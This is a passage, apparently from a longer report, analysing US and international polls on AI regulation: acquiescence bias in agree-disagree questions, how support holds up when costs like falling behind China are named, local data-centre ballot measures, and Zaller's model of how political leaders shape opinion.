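Hill and Roberts first reported more acquiescence among less educated people, as researchers had believed since the 1960s. But their data had a coding error in the education levels of 14 respondents, and correcting it reversed the result, so that people with postgraduate degrees looked the most prone to agree. Cruz and colleagues, whose study began with this puzzle, found the same pattern on Lucid in 2025 but no relation with education on Bovitz. They attribute the Lucid pattern to people who lie about having a postgraduate degree and then click through the survey without reading it. Attention checks reduced the problem but didn't solve it. The graduates in a cheap online poll are therefore a risky stand-in for experts, since some may have lied about their degrees.

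Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about screening. Pew measured acquiescence by counting people who answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions. Trap questions and an automated screening service improved the data somewhat. Matching respondents to voter files made the results slightly worse, because it mostly removed genuine people who had declined to give a name or address.

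### Giving people a reason to agree

Many agree–disagree items also contain an argument. YouGov tested the effect of this in Britain by asking each person one of three questions, chosen at random, about the European Convention on Human Rights.

| Question | Leave | Stay | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree: the UK should leave so that it can better control who enters the country | 38% | 41% | 21% |
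| Agree or disagree: the UK should remain so that everyone has strict legal protection of their rights | 21% | 61% | 18% |
| Should the UK withdraw or stay? | 20% | 48% | 32% |

The first wording raised support for leaving by 18 points compared with the neutral question, and the second raised support for staying by 13. All of the extra support for staying came from people who would otherwise have given no opinion, not from people who wanted to leave.

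In a second experiment, YouGov asked whether the British government was doing enough to help Ukraine. In two agree–disagree versions of the question, 22% and 24% said it was doing too little. When people could choose between "too little", "too much" and "about right", 17% said "too little".

YouGov concluded that leading arguments matter much more than acquiescence. But the first experiment mixes the two, because both leading questions also used an agree-disagree format. If the format alone added 5 to 7 points, as it did in the Ukraine experiment, the arguments added 6 to 13. YouGov chose the human rights convention because few people have a firm opinion about it, and thought views on Ukraine were better formed. Most Americans say they know little about AI, so AI policy probably resembles the convention more than it resembles Ukraine.

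### Support for slowing AI

The best evidence on acquiescence in AI polls comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to the moral status of AI and animals. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes a special wave of the survey, which polled 1,099 US adults recruited through commercial online panels between May and July 2023.

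Two of the statements were opposites. One was "I support government regulation that slows down AI development", and the other replaced "support" with "oppose". According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 71% agreed with the first and 37% with the second. Since these add up to 108%, some people must have agreed with both.

To estimate the effect, suppose that a share a of respondents agree with any statement, and that a share s of the others support slowing AI. The two results are then:

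a + (1 − a)s = 0.71

a + (1 − a)(1 − s) = 0.37

Adding the two equations gives 1 + a = 1.08, so a is 0.08. Putting that into the first equation gives s = (0.71 − 0.08) / 0.92, or about 68%. Hill and Roberts' method gives almost the same answer, 67%, by averaging the 71% who endorsed slowing AI by agreeing with the first statement and the 63% who did so by not agreeing with the second. Acquiescence therefore added only 3 or 4 points to a majority of about two thirds.

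The calculation is rough because people don't divide so neatly. The 8% is the share who agreed with both statements minus the share who rejected both, so more than 8% may have contradicted themselves. The same people saw both statements, and some may have noticed the conflict and made their answers match. The percentages also leave out people with no opinion, who may have been a different group for each statement.

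The average answers lead to a similar conclusion. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports them on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 4.90 for supporting regulation that slows AI and 3.40 for opposing it. If everyone had answered consistently, the second average would have been 8 − 4.90, or 3.10. Splitting the 0.30 difference equally between the two statements lowers average support to 4.75. Acquiescence therefore accounts for about a sixth of the distance between the public's average answer of 4.90 and the neutral midpoint of 4.

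The wording also makes the public look slightly more united. If agreement is scored as +1 and everything else as −1, the spread is 0.91 on the statement supporting regulation and 0.97 on the one opposing it. The corrected figure of 68% gives a spread of 0.93.

### The proposed six-month pause

In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in developing the most powerful AI systems. Another two AIMS questions both asked whether people would support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, so they aren't a reversed pair, though they look like one. One first mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". The other first mentioned critics who argued that AI research could bring enormous social and economic benefits.

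Support for a pause was 69.1% after the case for it and 65.9% after the case against. Because both figures measure support for a pause, someone who supported it both times was consistent. The figures would imply that at least 35% of people had contradicted themselves only if the second measured support for carrying on without a pause. The two questions test whether arguments change people's minds, and the critics' argument lowered support by only about 3 points.

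That may understate how much arguments matter, since people who have just supported a pause may not want to change their answer a moment later. Support also varied between polls, from 51% to 69%. AI Impacts lists a 2023 YouGov poll in which 58% supported a six-month pause and 23% opposed it. When the research group Rethink Priorities showed people messages from both sides, 51% supported a pause on AI research and 25% opposed one. The pollsters used different samples and described slightly different pauses, so the range doesn't measure the effect of the arguments. Supporters far outnumbered opponents in both of the polls that AI Impacts lists.

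### Answers to a balanced item

The AIMS survey also asked what people thought of the pace of AI development, in a question that did not offer "agree" as an answer. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report that 48.9% said it was too fast, 30.0% fine and 2.5% too slow, while 18.6% were not sure.

The 71% who supported slowing AI excludes people with no opinion, while the share who said the pace is "too fast" includes them and falls short of a majority. Excluding unsure people from the pace question raises "too fast" to 60%. Acquiescence can account for 3 or 4 points of the remaining 11-point difference. The rest probably reflects a difference in what the questions mean, because someone can think the current pace is fine and still accept regulation that slows it.

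Anthis and colleagues conclude that support for slowing AI holds up after accounting for acquiescence bias, and the figures support this. People who don't support slowing AI look like opponents on the agree–disagree item, but on the balanced item nearly all of them are content with the current pace or unsure, and only one person in forty wants AI to move faster.

Acquiescence can also create false links between opinions, since people who agree with everything will appear both worried and in favour of any policy. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) reports 160 tests in which the bias varied with the sample and the subject, and sometimes made a negative relationship look positive or a positive one look negative. Bullock and colleagues found that people who thought AI was dangerous were much more likely to support bans on advanced AI (a correlation of 0.64). The statements about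 danger and bans were all worded in the same direction, so acquiescence must have raised that figure somewhat. Perceived danger had a correlation of 0.60 with support for slowing AI, even though one of the three statements measuring that support was reversed. This suggests that most of the link between worry and policy is real, although a single reversed statement removes only part of the bias.

### Strict regulation

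Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues report in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that 58% of Americans agreed the government should strictly regulate AI, in a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll from April 2025. The poll didn't include a reversed statement for comparison, but other answers limit how many people could have been agreeing regardless of what a statement said. Only 21% said AI would make people less lonely, and 22% said it would improve the economy. Anyone who agrees with everything would have said both, so such people made up at most 21% of the sample.

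If they did make up 21%, support for strict regulation among everyone else would be (0.58 − 0.21) / 0.79, or 47%. Using the AIMS survey's 8% instead gives 54%. The second figure is more plausible, because 21% is right only if nobody sincerely expects AI to reduce loneliness. Neither calculation accounts for people who agree only with statements that sound reasonable, and "AI should be strictly regulated" probably sounds reasonable to more people than "AI will make people less lonely".

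Majorities of both parties agreed with the statement (66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans). Eichen and colleagues describe the parties as "of one mind" on regulation, which is too strong given the 12-point gap. They found that party had no significant effect once they accounted for ideology, age, education and other traits. But Democrats are mostly liberal and Republicans mostly conservative, so accounting for ideology removes much of what separates the parties.

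### Experts who agree with everything

The research organisation MITRE, which works mainly for the US government, put four statements to technology experts and the public in autumn 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. MITRE (2023) reports the share of each group who agreed.

| Statement, shortened | Technology experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Industry should invest more in AI assurance to protect the public | 92% | 70% |
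| AI should be regulated to ensure adequate consumer protection | 91% | 82% |
| I am concerned about deepfakes and other artificial content | 89% | 77% |
| AI's primary purpose is to assist, enhance and empower consumers | 85% | 71% |

On regulation, the experts look much more united than the public. With agreement scored as +1 and everything else as −1, their spread is 0.57, compared with 0.77 for the public. But the experts agreed more with every statement, including the one that praised AI. They may have had more opinions on the subject, or they may have been more inclined to agree with any statement, and we can't tell which without reversed statements.

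The sample is also a problem. MITRE's *Harris AI Poll* describes its 200 experts as people who worked in technology, followed technology issues, read technology publications, went to conferences and belonged to professional associations. These criteria fit a keen technology worker better than an AI researcher. Respondents also had to say "yes" to several questions to qualify, which could select for people who say "yes" a lot.

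On Pew's balanced question, only 56% of AI experts worried more about too little regulation than too much, and the experts were slightly more divided than the public. The Pew and MITRE surveys were run in different years, with different experts and different questions, so the format can't explain all of the difference between their results. Still, only the MITRE poll would lead a reader to conclude that experts were nearly unanimous about regulation.

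Two of MITRE's statements also included protecting consumers or the public as a reason to agree. One of them recommended more spending on AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems work safely and as intended. MITRE does this work itself, as it says in its description of the poll. It may not have designed the statement to get high agreement, but a pollster with less at stake might have asked who should pay for the checks.

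Ordinary Americans did not agree with everything MITRE asked them. In a second poll in July 2023, only 39% said that current AI was safe and secure, down 9 points from the first poll, according to MITRE's *Public Trust in AI Technology Declines Amid Release of Consumer AI Tools* (2023).

### Polls by advocacy groups

Some widely quoted polls come from organisations that campaign for AI regulation. The AI Policy Institute, an American think tank, says its core mission is to show that the public has valid concerns about AI and wants guidance and regulation from politicians. Its sister organisation, the AI Policy Network, campaigns for AI policies.

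In early 2026 the AI Policy Institute polled likely voters in eight states, most with competitive Senate races, and in ten closely contested House districts. Its *New Polling* reports that 81% in both polls preferred "guardrails" on AI, while 6% in the states and 8% in the districts preferred no regulation. But few people would choose no regulation for any powerful technology, and "guardrails" is an appealing word that can cover anything from a warning label to a licence. Americans were much more divided when Public First, a research company, asked them to choose between staying at the technological frontier (43%) and developing AI responsibly even if other countries took the lead (35%).

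One of the AI Policy Institute's earlier questions combined two claims. In 2023, its *Poll* found that 73% agreed that the United States is a leader in technology and should therefore be a leader in setting the rules for AI. Someone who is proud of American technology but doubtful about new rules has no good way to answer that question.

One-sided wording does not always produce a majority. A January 2025 poll asked voters about a bill to make the government's AI Safety Institute permanent. The question listed several things the bill would do, such as setting up testing facilities and prize competitions, but no costs or objections. Yet the AI Policy Institute (2025) found only 47% in support, with 16% opposed and 38% not sure. A press release could accurately report this as three-to-one support, and an opponent could accurately report that most voters did not support the bill.

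That ratio is close to the one Pew found among the public with its balanced question, so advocates did not invent the majority. But the very lopsided results, such as 81% to 6%, depend on the alternative that advocates' polls offer.

The content of a proposal can also matter more than the format of the question. In one of the institute's 2023 results listed by AI Impacts, 62% agreed that it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", and 26% disagreed. In another, when people could choose between slowing AI down and developing it more quickly, 72% chose to slow it down and 12% to speed it up. If acquiescence were the main influence, the agree–disagree question should have had more support. It had less, presumably because stopping AI is more drastic than slowing it. In a separate poll by Data for Progress, a progressive research firm, 56% agreed with a message for slowing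 AI and 35% with a message against, so people were evidently paying attention to which side they were agreeing with.

### Do officeholders look united for the same reason?

The near-unanimous results among politicians also come from agree–disagree items. In the 2021 survey of American state legislators, 96% agreed that AI should be "carefully managed", but only 65% preferred regulating now to waiting, and about 48% chose formal regulation over milder options.

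Acquiescence can't explain most of the drop from 96% to 48%, because the three questions asked for increasingly specific commitments. A legislator who thinks companies can manage AI carefully by themselves could sincerely agree with the first statement. But so many respondents agreed with it that it couldn't show a large party gap. Only about five of the 129 didn't agree, and even if all five were Democrats, the smaller party in the sample, the gap would be about 12 points, compared with 29 on formal regulation.

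For local officials, the comparison between the parties is more reliable than the overall level of support. If the same share a of each party agrees with everything, the measured party gap is (1 − a) times the real one. If a is 8%, the 16-point gap measured in 2023 on whether the government should regulate AI implies a real gap of about 17 points. Acquiescence would have to be very common to hide a deep division, unless one party were much more prone to it than the other.

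It is hard to say whether officials are less prone to acquiescence than the public. Their schooling doesn't guarantee that they are, because Cruz and colleagues found no relation between acquiescence and education on the better of their two panels. Some researchers think people tend to agree with a statement when they have no opinion about it. If so, AI researchers should do this less than the public on questions about AI, but local officials, many of whom felt unprepared to deal with AI, might do it just as much. A survey could test this by giving a random half of the officials the statement that the government should not regulate AI.

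## Does public support hold when regulation has a cost?

In most AI polls, people can support regulation without giving anything up. But regulation can slow useful technology, raise prices or help a rival country get ahead, and some pollsters have started to include these trade-offs in their questions. Nearly all of this evidence is American.

### Falling behind China

The results of two 2026 polls seem to conflict on whether Americans would risk their country's lead over China. In April, the polling company Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters, and a majority wanted stricter rules for AI even if that meant potentially ceding the lead to China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). In September, 63% of respondents to the Politico Poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable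 to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

The wording probably explains part of the difference. Change Research asked about stricter rules, and people can want safety tests or data protection without wanting AI to develop more slowly. They may also doubt that such rules would make the country lose its lead. It is harder to doubt that a slowdown would, because a country that slows down while its rival doesn't will lose ground.

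Politico also surveyed adults rather than registered voters, and did so five months later, after AI company leaders had asked for a slowdown. The difference between a "majority" and a "split" may also be small. If one poll had found 52% for caution and the other 46%, both descriptions would be fair, and a change of wording can easily move support by 6 points.

Fear of China can't be the only reason for the split in the Politico Poll. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 48% agreed AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause in development. The argument against a pause in that question was AI's potential benefits, not competition with China, yet support still fell just short of a majority. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 58% wanted a pause and 28% wanted to keep building powerful AI. Trump voters were almost evenly divided,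 at 44% and 40%, although 60% saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity.

In a March poll of 1,000 registered voters, 43% said the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation, 33% said it was strict regulation that might allow countries like China to take the lead, and 23% were not sure (Napolitan News Service, 2026). That is a clear lead for regulation but well short of a consensus.

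In an older poll, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked the same people about AI development before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support for limits on rapid development fell from 66% to 50%, and support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%, so the lead for limits shrank from 47 points to 17. Since the same people answered both times, differences between samples can't explain the shift. But they had just heard about a threat from China, with no matching reminder of the dangers of AI, so the drop shows the immediate effect of a one-sided argument.

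The non-profit Fathom polled 2,036 people in January and February 2026. It first asked how important various goals were, then attached costs to them, and finally made people choose between them. According to Fathom's *AI Governance*, 83% supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence until people understand the risks better, when the question mentioned no cost. But when people had to choose between international coordination on such systems and the United States keeping full control of its own path, only 49% chose coordination, while 41% chose US control.

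Cost may not explain all of that fall, since some people could want their own government to slow AI down without involving other countries. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison. Support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it would require the US to cede control, so naming that cost removed more than a quarter of the supporters.

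Costs of this kind also divide the parties. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports on a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, in which 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. But the party gap was about 20 points on whether the US should coordinate with other countries on AI. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans wanted the country to act independently.

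### Slower innovation

Americans are much more willing to accept slower AI progress when no other country benefits from the delay. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans favored maintaining the rules.

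The same survey found that 79% thought it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% must have wanted both the rules and a US lead. Respondents didn't have to choose between the two, because developing AI more slowly is not the same as losing to China. The word "maintain" in Gallup's question also implies that the rules already exist, which makes them sound less burdensome than new ones.

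The table compares this result with some of the other trade-offs. One row comes from an earlier Fox News poll, which Balara (2025) describes in *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

| Survey | Cautious option | Rival option | Cautious | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% | 9% |
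| Fox News, May 2026 | Protect the public | Promote innovation | 80% | 19% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% |
| America's New Majority Project, after considering China | Limit rapid development | Develop AI as quickly as possible | 50% | 33% |
| Napolitan, March 2026 | Limited regulation is the bigger risk | Strict rules that might help China lead are the bigger risk | 43% | 33% |
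| Fathom, early 2026 | Coordinate internationally on general AI | Keep full US control | 49% | 41% |

The cautious option won every time, by margins of 8 to 71 points. Mentioning China isn't enough to shrink the margin, since the December Fox News poll did so and caution still won by about 60 points. That question offered staying ahead of China as a reason to move fast but didn't say that a cautious country would fall behind, so people could choose caution and assume that the lead was safe.

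A larger experiment tested safety against innovation in seven countries. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), the survey company Dynata questioned 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals had three features, which the researchers varied at random:

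- the purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI;
- either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules;
- the rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

This design, called a conjoint experiment, combines features at random, so any difference in how often people choose safety proposals and innovation proposals must come from the proposals' purpose or from sampling error. The difference was 12 percentage points, about four times the effect of either other feature.

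That figure understates the preference for safety in a direct contest, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose. People chose safety proposals about 56% of the time overall and innovation proposals about 44%. When both proposals in a pair were about safety, each had a 50% chance on average. If q is the share who chose safety when it was up against innovation, then

0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × q = 56%

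which makes q about 61%. So safety beat innovation by roughly 61 to 39. This is a much closer result than Gallup's, in which 90% of the people who took a side chose safety. The conjoint respondents were weighing two other features at the same time, careless answers pull the result towards 50%, and the sample includes China and India, where the preference for safety was weakest. In the United States it was among the strongest.

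American respondents also preferred rules made by governments to rules made by firms, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Across the seven countries, left–right ideology made no difference to these choices. Lundgren and Tallberg use "elites" to mean highly educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs. This group also favoured safety over innovation, but less strongly than the general sample. Few of its members would have any influence over AI policy.

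Participants in the experiment chose between a safety proposal and an innovation proposal, but choosing safety didn't require them to accept a specific downside, such as slower medical research or a Chinese lead. The separate finding that people in all seven countries strongly support regulation comes from an agree–disagree question, a format prone to acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content.

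### Support after hearing both sides

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation shows people the arguments before asking for a decision. It surveyed 1,202 US adults in July and August 2025, and experts from both sides of the debate reviewed the material. The program's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces the questionnaire.

One proposal would require new AI programs to pass a test before anyone could use them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover. Respondents read five arguments for it and five against, alternating between the two sides and ending with one against, and rated how convincing each one was. They then rated the proposal from 0 to 10 and said whether they favoured or opposed it.

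Between 77% and 84% of respondents found each argument for the proposal convincing, compared with 59% to 69% for each argument against it. One argument against it was that the tests would hurt innovation and that companies would pass their expenses on to consumers. This was convincing to 60% of respondents, including 65% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats. Yet 79% then favoured the proposal, so at least 39% found the argument about costs convincing and still wanted the tests.

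Some of that support was lukewarm. Only 70% of the sample rated the proposal above 5, which the scale labelled "just tolerable", so at least 9% favoured a proposal they found tolerable at best. Support was much lower among independents (63%) than in either party.

The programme found similar majorities for other proposals. The table combines figures from the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) with results from a national survey of 2,509 adults in February 2026, reported in its *Common Ground 2026* (2026). Deepfakes are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI.

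| Proposal | Republicans, 2025 | Democrats, 2025 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test AI before its use in important decisions | 84% | 81% | 78% | 82% |
| Let the government audit such AI already in use | 82% | 78% | 73% | 77% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 83% | 78% | 85% | 83% |
| Require labels on public deepfakes | 83% | 81% | 89% | 88% |
| Seek a treaty banning weapons that fire without human control | 75% | 77% | 81% | 82% |

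No party gap in the table is larger than 5 points. In May and June 2026 the programme also surveyed 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts. Majorities of both parties supported every proposal in every state and district. The lowest support for testing AI in advance in any of them was 65% among Democrats and 69% among Republicans, and the lowest for audits was 59% in both parties. Chance must account for some of these low figures, since a district sample could be as small as 400 people, and each party made up only part of it.

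The 2026 results are weaker evidence about costs than the 2025 results because they include no ratings of opposing arguments. In its general description of its surveys, the programme says it informs people about proposals and has them deliberate.

The 2025 survey is good evidence that people don't support these rules merely because they have never heard an objection. It can't show how much the objections reduced support, because the programme didn't ask for a decision before presenting them and had no random comparison group that didn't see the arguments.

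The survey also gave both sides equal space and had everyone read both, whereas in a real campaign one side may have far more money and many voters hear only one side. The survey didn't attribute its arguments to anyone, but voters would know whether an argument came from a politician they trusted or one they disliked. Campaigners can also repeat an argument for months, adapt it to whatever is working, and attack the text of a bill, including details that a summary leaves out. The opposing argument that did best warned that federal officials could slip their own political bias into the tests. It was not about costs, and 69% of respondents found it convincing, including 73% of Republicans.

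### Money

Pollsters have rarely asked people how much they would pay for AI safety. The usual method, called contingent valuation, is to describe a policy and ask each respondent whether they would pay a randomly chosen amount for it, such as $5, $20 or $50 a month. The fall in support as the amount rises shows how much people value the policy. People tend to say they would pay more than they actually would, but their answers would still be more informative than answers to a question that mentions no price.

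Economists can also calculate what people ought to be willing to pay, based on the value people place on their lives in other decisions. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value one life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of national income per head. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 per person per year. Jones concludes that spending about 5% of national income each year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of a year's income in reduced economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

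This calculation doesn't show that Americans would vote for such spending. They would first have to believe the risk is that large and that the money would reduce it. The figure for the value of a life is also based on small, familiar risks, and people may treat an unfamiliar risk to everyone differently.

The closest evidence about the public is its support for rules whose costs fall on someone else. In Fathom's survey, 87% still thought it important to hold companies accountable for harms when the question said this would create liability risks for them. Most respondents would not expect to pay for that themselves. They were less enthusiastic about measures the government might have to pay for. Only 36% thought it very important for the government to build public AI infrastructure, compared with 90% for child safety.

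### Lost convenience and services

The first drawback of regulation that people notice would probably be a longer wait for a useful product, or the loss of one they already have. In Fathom's survey, 86% considered it important to verify that AI systems are trustworthy "even if it slows innovation", almost the same share as without that condition. But respondents could agree with this without having to choose between two products or two release dates.

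When people had to choose, they disagreed about what they would accept to achieve even child safety, which almost everyone supported. Fathom reports that the public was split between requiring verification before a product's launch and allowing faster release with continued monitoring. Those who preferred faster release may have thought monitoring would work better, rather than putting convenience first.

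Fathom also found that the heaviest users of AI were consistently the most willing to give up governance for speed. They were more likely to be young, male and Republican, so something other than their AI use may explain their views. If using AI does make people less willing to wait for it, support for strict rules could weaken as the technology spreads. Nearly two thirds of respondents already used AI at least once a week.

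Delayed cures might be the hardest effect of regulation to defend. The AI company Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that 48% ranked curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, compared with 23% for making life easier. A campaign against regulation could therefore do better by talking about delayed cures than about inconvenience. Anthropic didn't ask whether people would accept slower cures in return for more safety.

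### What happens in a vote

On 3 November 2026, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The measures they approved included five complete bans and twelve partial ones. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centres.

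These votes are better evidence of how people view the local burdens of data centres than of how they view AI risk, because people could have the same complaints about an aluminium smelter. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists voters' worries as water and electricity use, land use, noise, and pressure on local grids and utilities. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasises anger over utility bills and pollution. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, explains that data centres were an issue in statewide races in Texas, where one grievance was a sales tax exemption for them projected to cost about $3.3 billion.

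The votes also reverse the usual trade-off of AI safety rules, which require people to give something up now to avoid a harm that may never come. Limiting a local data centre spares residents higher bills and noise, though they give up jobs and tax revenue that the town may not have been counting on. The company can build somewhere else, so the town's decision barely affects how fast AI develops.

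Worries about AI itself may still have contributed. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% preferred a ban. Only 38% did when the alternative came with rules on safety, security and transparency and with job protections such as retraining. If people objected only to noise and water use, rules for the AI run there should not have changed their answers. But the job protections may account for some of the drop, and two thirds of the support for a ban remained even with the rules and protections.

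The 41 places weren't a random sample of the country, since measures usually reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. Counting places rather than people also gives a narrow win the same weight as a landslide. But the results fit the polls. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, and 71% of people there favoured a temporary ban on new data centres in an October survey by Bowling Green State University cited by Trapnell.

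Policies sometimes get less support in votes than in polls. In 2016, Maine and Nevada voted on measures to require background checks for gun sales between private individuals. National polls regularly found that more than 80% of Americans supported these checks. Nevada's measure passed with just over 50% of the vote, and Maine's failed with about 48%. Washington State passed a similar measure in 2014 with only about 59%.

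Part of the shortfall is because gun ownership is common in Maine and Nevada. But the poll questions were about a principle, while the measures were detailed laws that also affected some loans and gifts of guns. Opponents, led by the National Rifle Association, campaigned on those details. A voter who likes the idea but has doubts about the text can vote no and keep things as they are.

If support for testing AI in advance fell by 30 points, it would drop from 79% to 49%. Support for AI rules might fall less than that, because no group of voters is as attached to unregulated AI as many gun owners are to their guns. But AI companies can afford large campaigns, and they could attack many details of a testing law, such as who writes the tests.

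## How do political leaders shape what the public thinks?

Voters in a real campaign usually know which politicians support a proposal, and they can rely on these elite cues instead of knowledge of the policy. For example, someone who has never read a bill on testing AI can quickly form an opinion of it if they know that a senator they trust opposes it.

The best-known theory of how political leaders shape public opinion is political scientist John Zaller's, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In Zaller's account, people rarely have fixed attitudes on specific issues, so they answer pollsters with whatever ideas come to mind most easily. Political leaders supply many of those ideas through the news, so public opinion depends on which leaders' arguments reach which people. Zaller later called the book mainly an "organizational achievement" because its key ideas came from older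 studies, including Converse's work on weakly held opinions.

### Receiving and accepting a message

Zaller's theory is called the Receive–Accept–Sample model. "Sample" refers to the way people draw on whatever is at the top of their minds when they answer a question. Before that, a message can change someone's opinion only if the person receives it, which means coming across it and understanding it, and then accepts it:

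P(moved) = P(receives) × P(accepts, once received)

Attention to politics affects both how likely people are to receive a message and how likely they are to accept it. People who follow an issue closely receive more messages about it. They are also better at resisting messages that conflict with their values or party loyalties, because people resist only if they know enough to see the conflict, according to the course handout *John Zaller's RAS Model*. In a passage quoted in *The RAS Model*, a test of the theory, Zaller attributes this knowledge to "cueing messages". News that one's own party opposes an idea would be a cueing message.

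Suppose the leaders of one party argue for a new law. Attentive people have an 80% chance of receiving the message, and inattentive people have a 20% chance. The party's supporters have a 70% chance of accepting it, and its opponents have a 20% chance.

| | Supporters moved | Opponents moved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Inattentive | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.10 |

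The leaders' message divides attentive people four times as much as inattentive people, even though attentive people are no more loyal to their party. The difference arises because most inattentive people never hear the message.

If the leaders of both parties support the law, anyone who hears the message hears it from a trusted source and accepts it with a probability of 0.7. The message then persuades 56% of attentive people and 14% of inattentive people, whichever party they support. Zaller calls this the mainstream effect. Denmark's response to Covid-19 may be an example. The political scientist Rune Slothuus, quoted in Aarhus BSS's *When parties change their position, voters follow*, says broad agreement among Danish parties helped keep the public less divided over the measures than Americans were.

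Now suppose the second party's leaders campaign against the law just as hard. If each person moved towards the law counts as +1 and each person moved against it as −1, the average is 0.56 − 0.16, or 0.40, among attentive supporters of the first party and −0.40 among those of the second. The gap between them doubles to 0.80, compared with only 0.20 among inattentive people. If the parties are equal in size, average opinion across the whole public doesn't change.

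The example leaves out the effect of attention on resistance. If inattentive opponents don't notice that a message conflicts with their politics, those who receive it might accept it with a probability of 0.5, compared with 0.4 for moderately attentive opponents and 0.2 for very attentive ones. If the chances of receiving it are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the message persuades 10%, 20% and 16% of the three groups. The moderately attentive are the easiest to win over because they are more likely than the inattentive to hear the message and less likely than the very attentive to reject it.

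Opinion on older issues fits the prediction that attentive people divide most. *Policy Polarization among Party Elites and the Significance of Political Awareness* compares Americans' views on abortion, race and social welfare as party leaders moved apart over several decades. Only well-informed people's views became more partisan in response.

### Do voters follow their leaders?

A party's supporters may agree with its leaders because they adopt the leaders' views, or because they chose a party that already shared their own. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations with a single poll, but they can by interviewing the same people repeatedly. If people choose candidates based on policy, those who already agree with a candidate on an issue should move towards supporting that candidate once the issue becomes prominent. If people follow leaders, those who already support the candidate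 should move towards the candidate's position on the issue.

Gabriel Lenz, in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), compared voters' views before and after political upheavals. One case was the 2000 presidential election, in which George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security (public pension) contributions in the stock market and Al Gore opposed it. Lenz concludes in YouGov's *Informed voters should see psychiatrists* that voters usually choose a candidate for some other reason, such as the state of the economy, and then adopt the candidate's positions. According to *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012), a press release about the book, voters judge candidates on performance even when they disagree with them on policy.

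Experiments can isolate the effect of a leader's cue by randomly choosing who sees it, but it is hard to find a leader who could plausibly take either side. In *Does Party Trump Ideology*, Barber and Pope (2018) used Donald Trump to test party loyalty against ideology, because he had made both liberal and conservative statements on many issues. They asked people about policies, telling some that Trump took the liberal position and others that he took the conservative one. The people most likely to follow the cue in either direction were strong Republicans, self-described conservatives, people who approved of Trump and people who knew little about politics.

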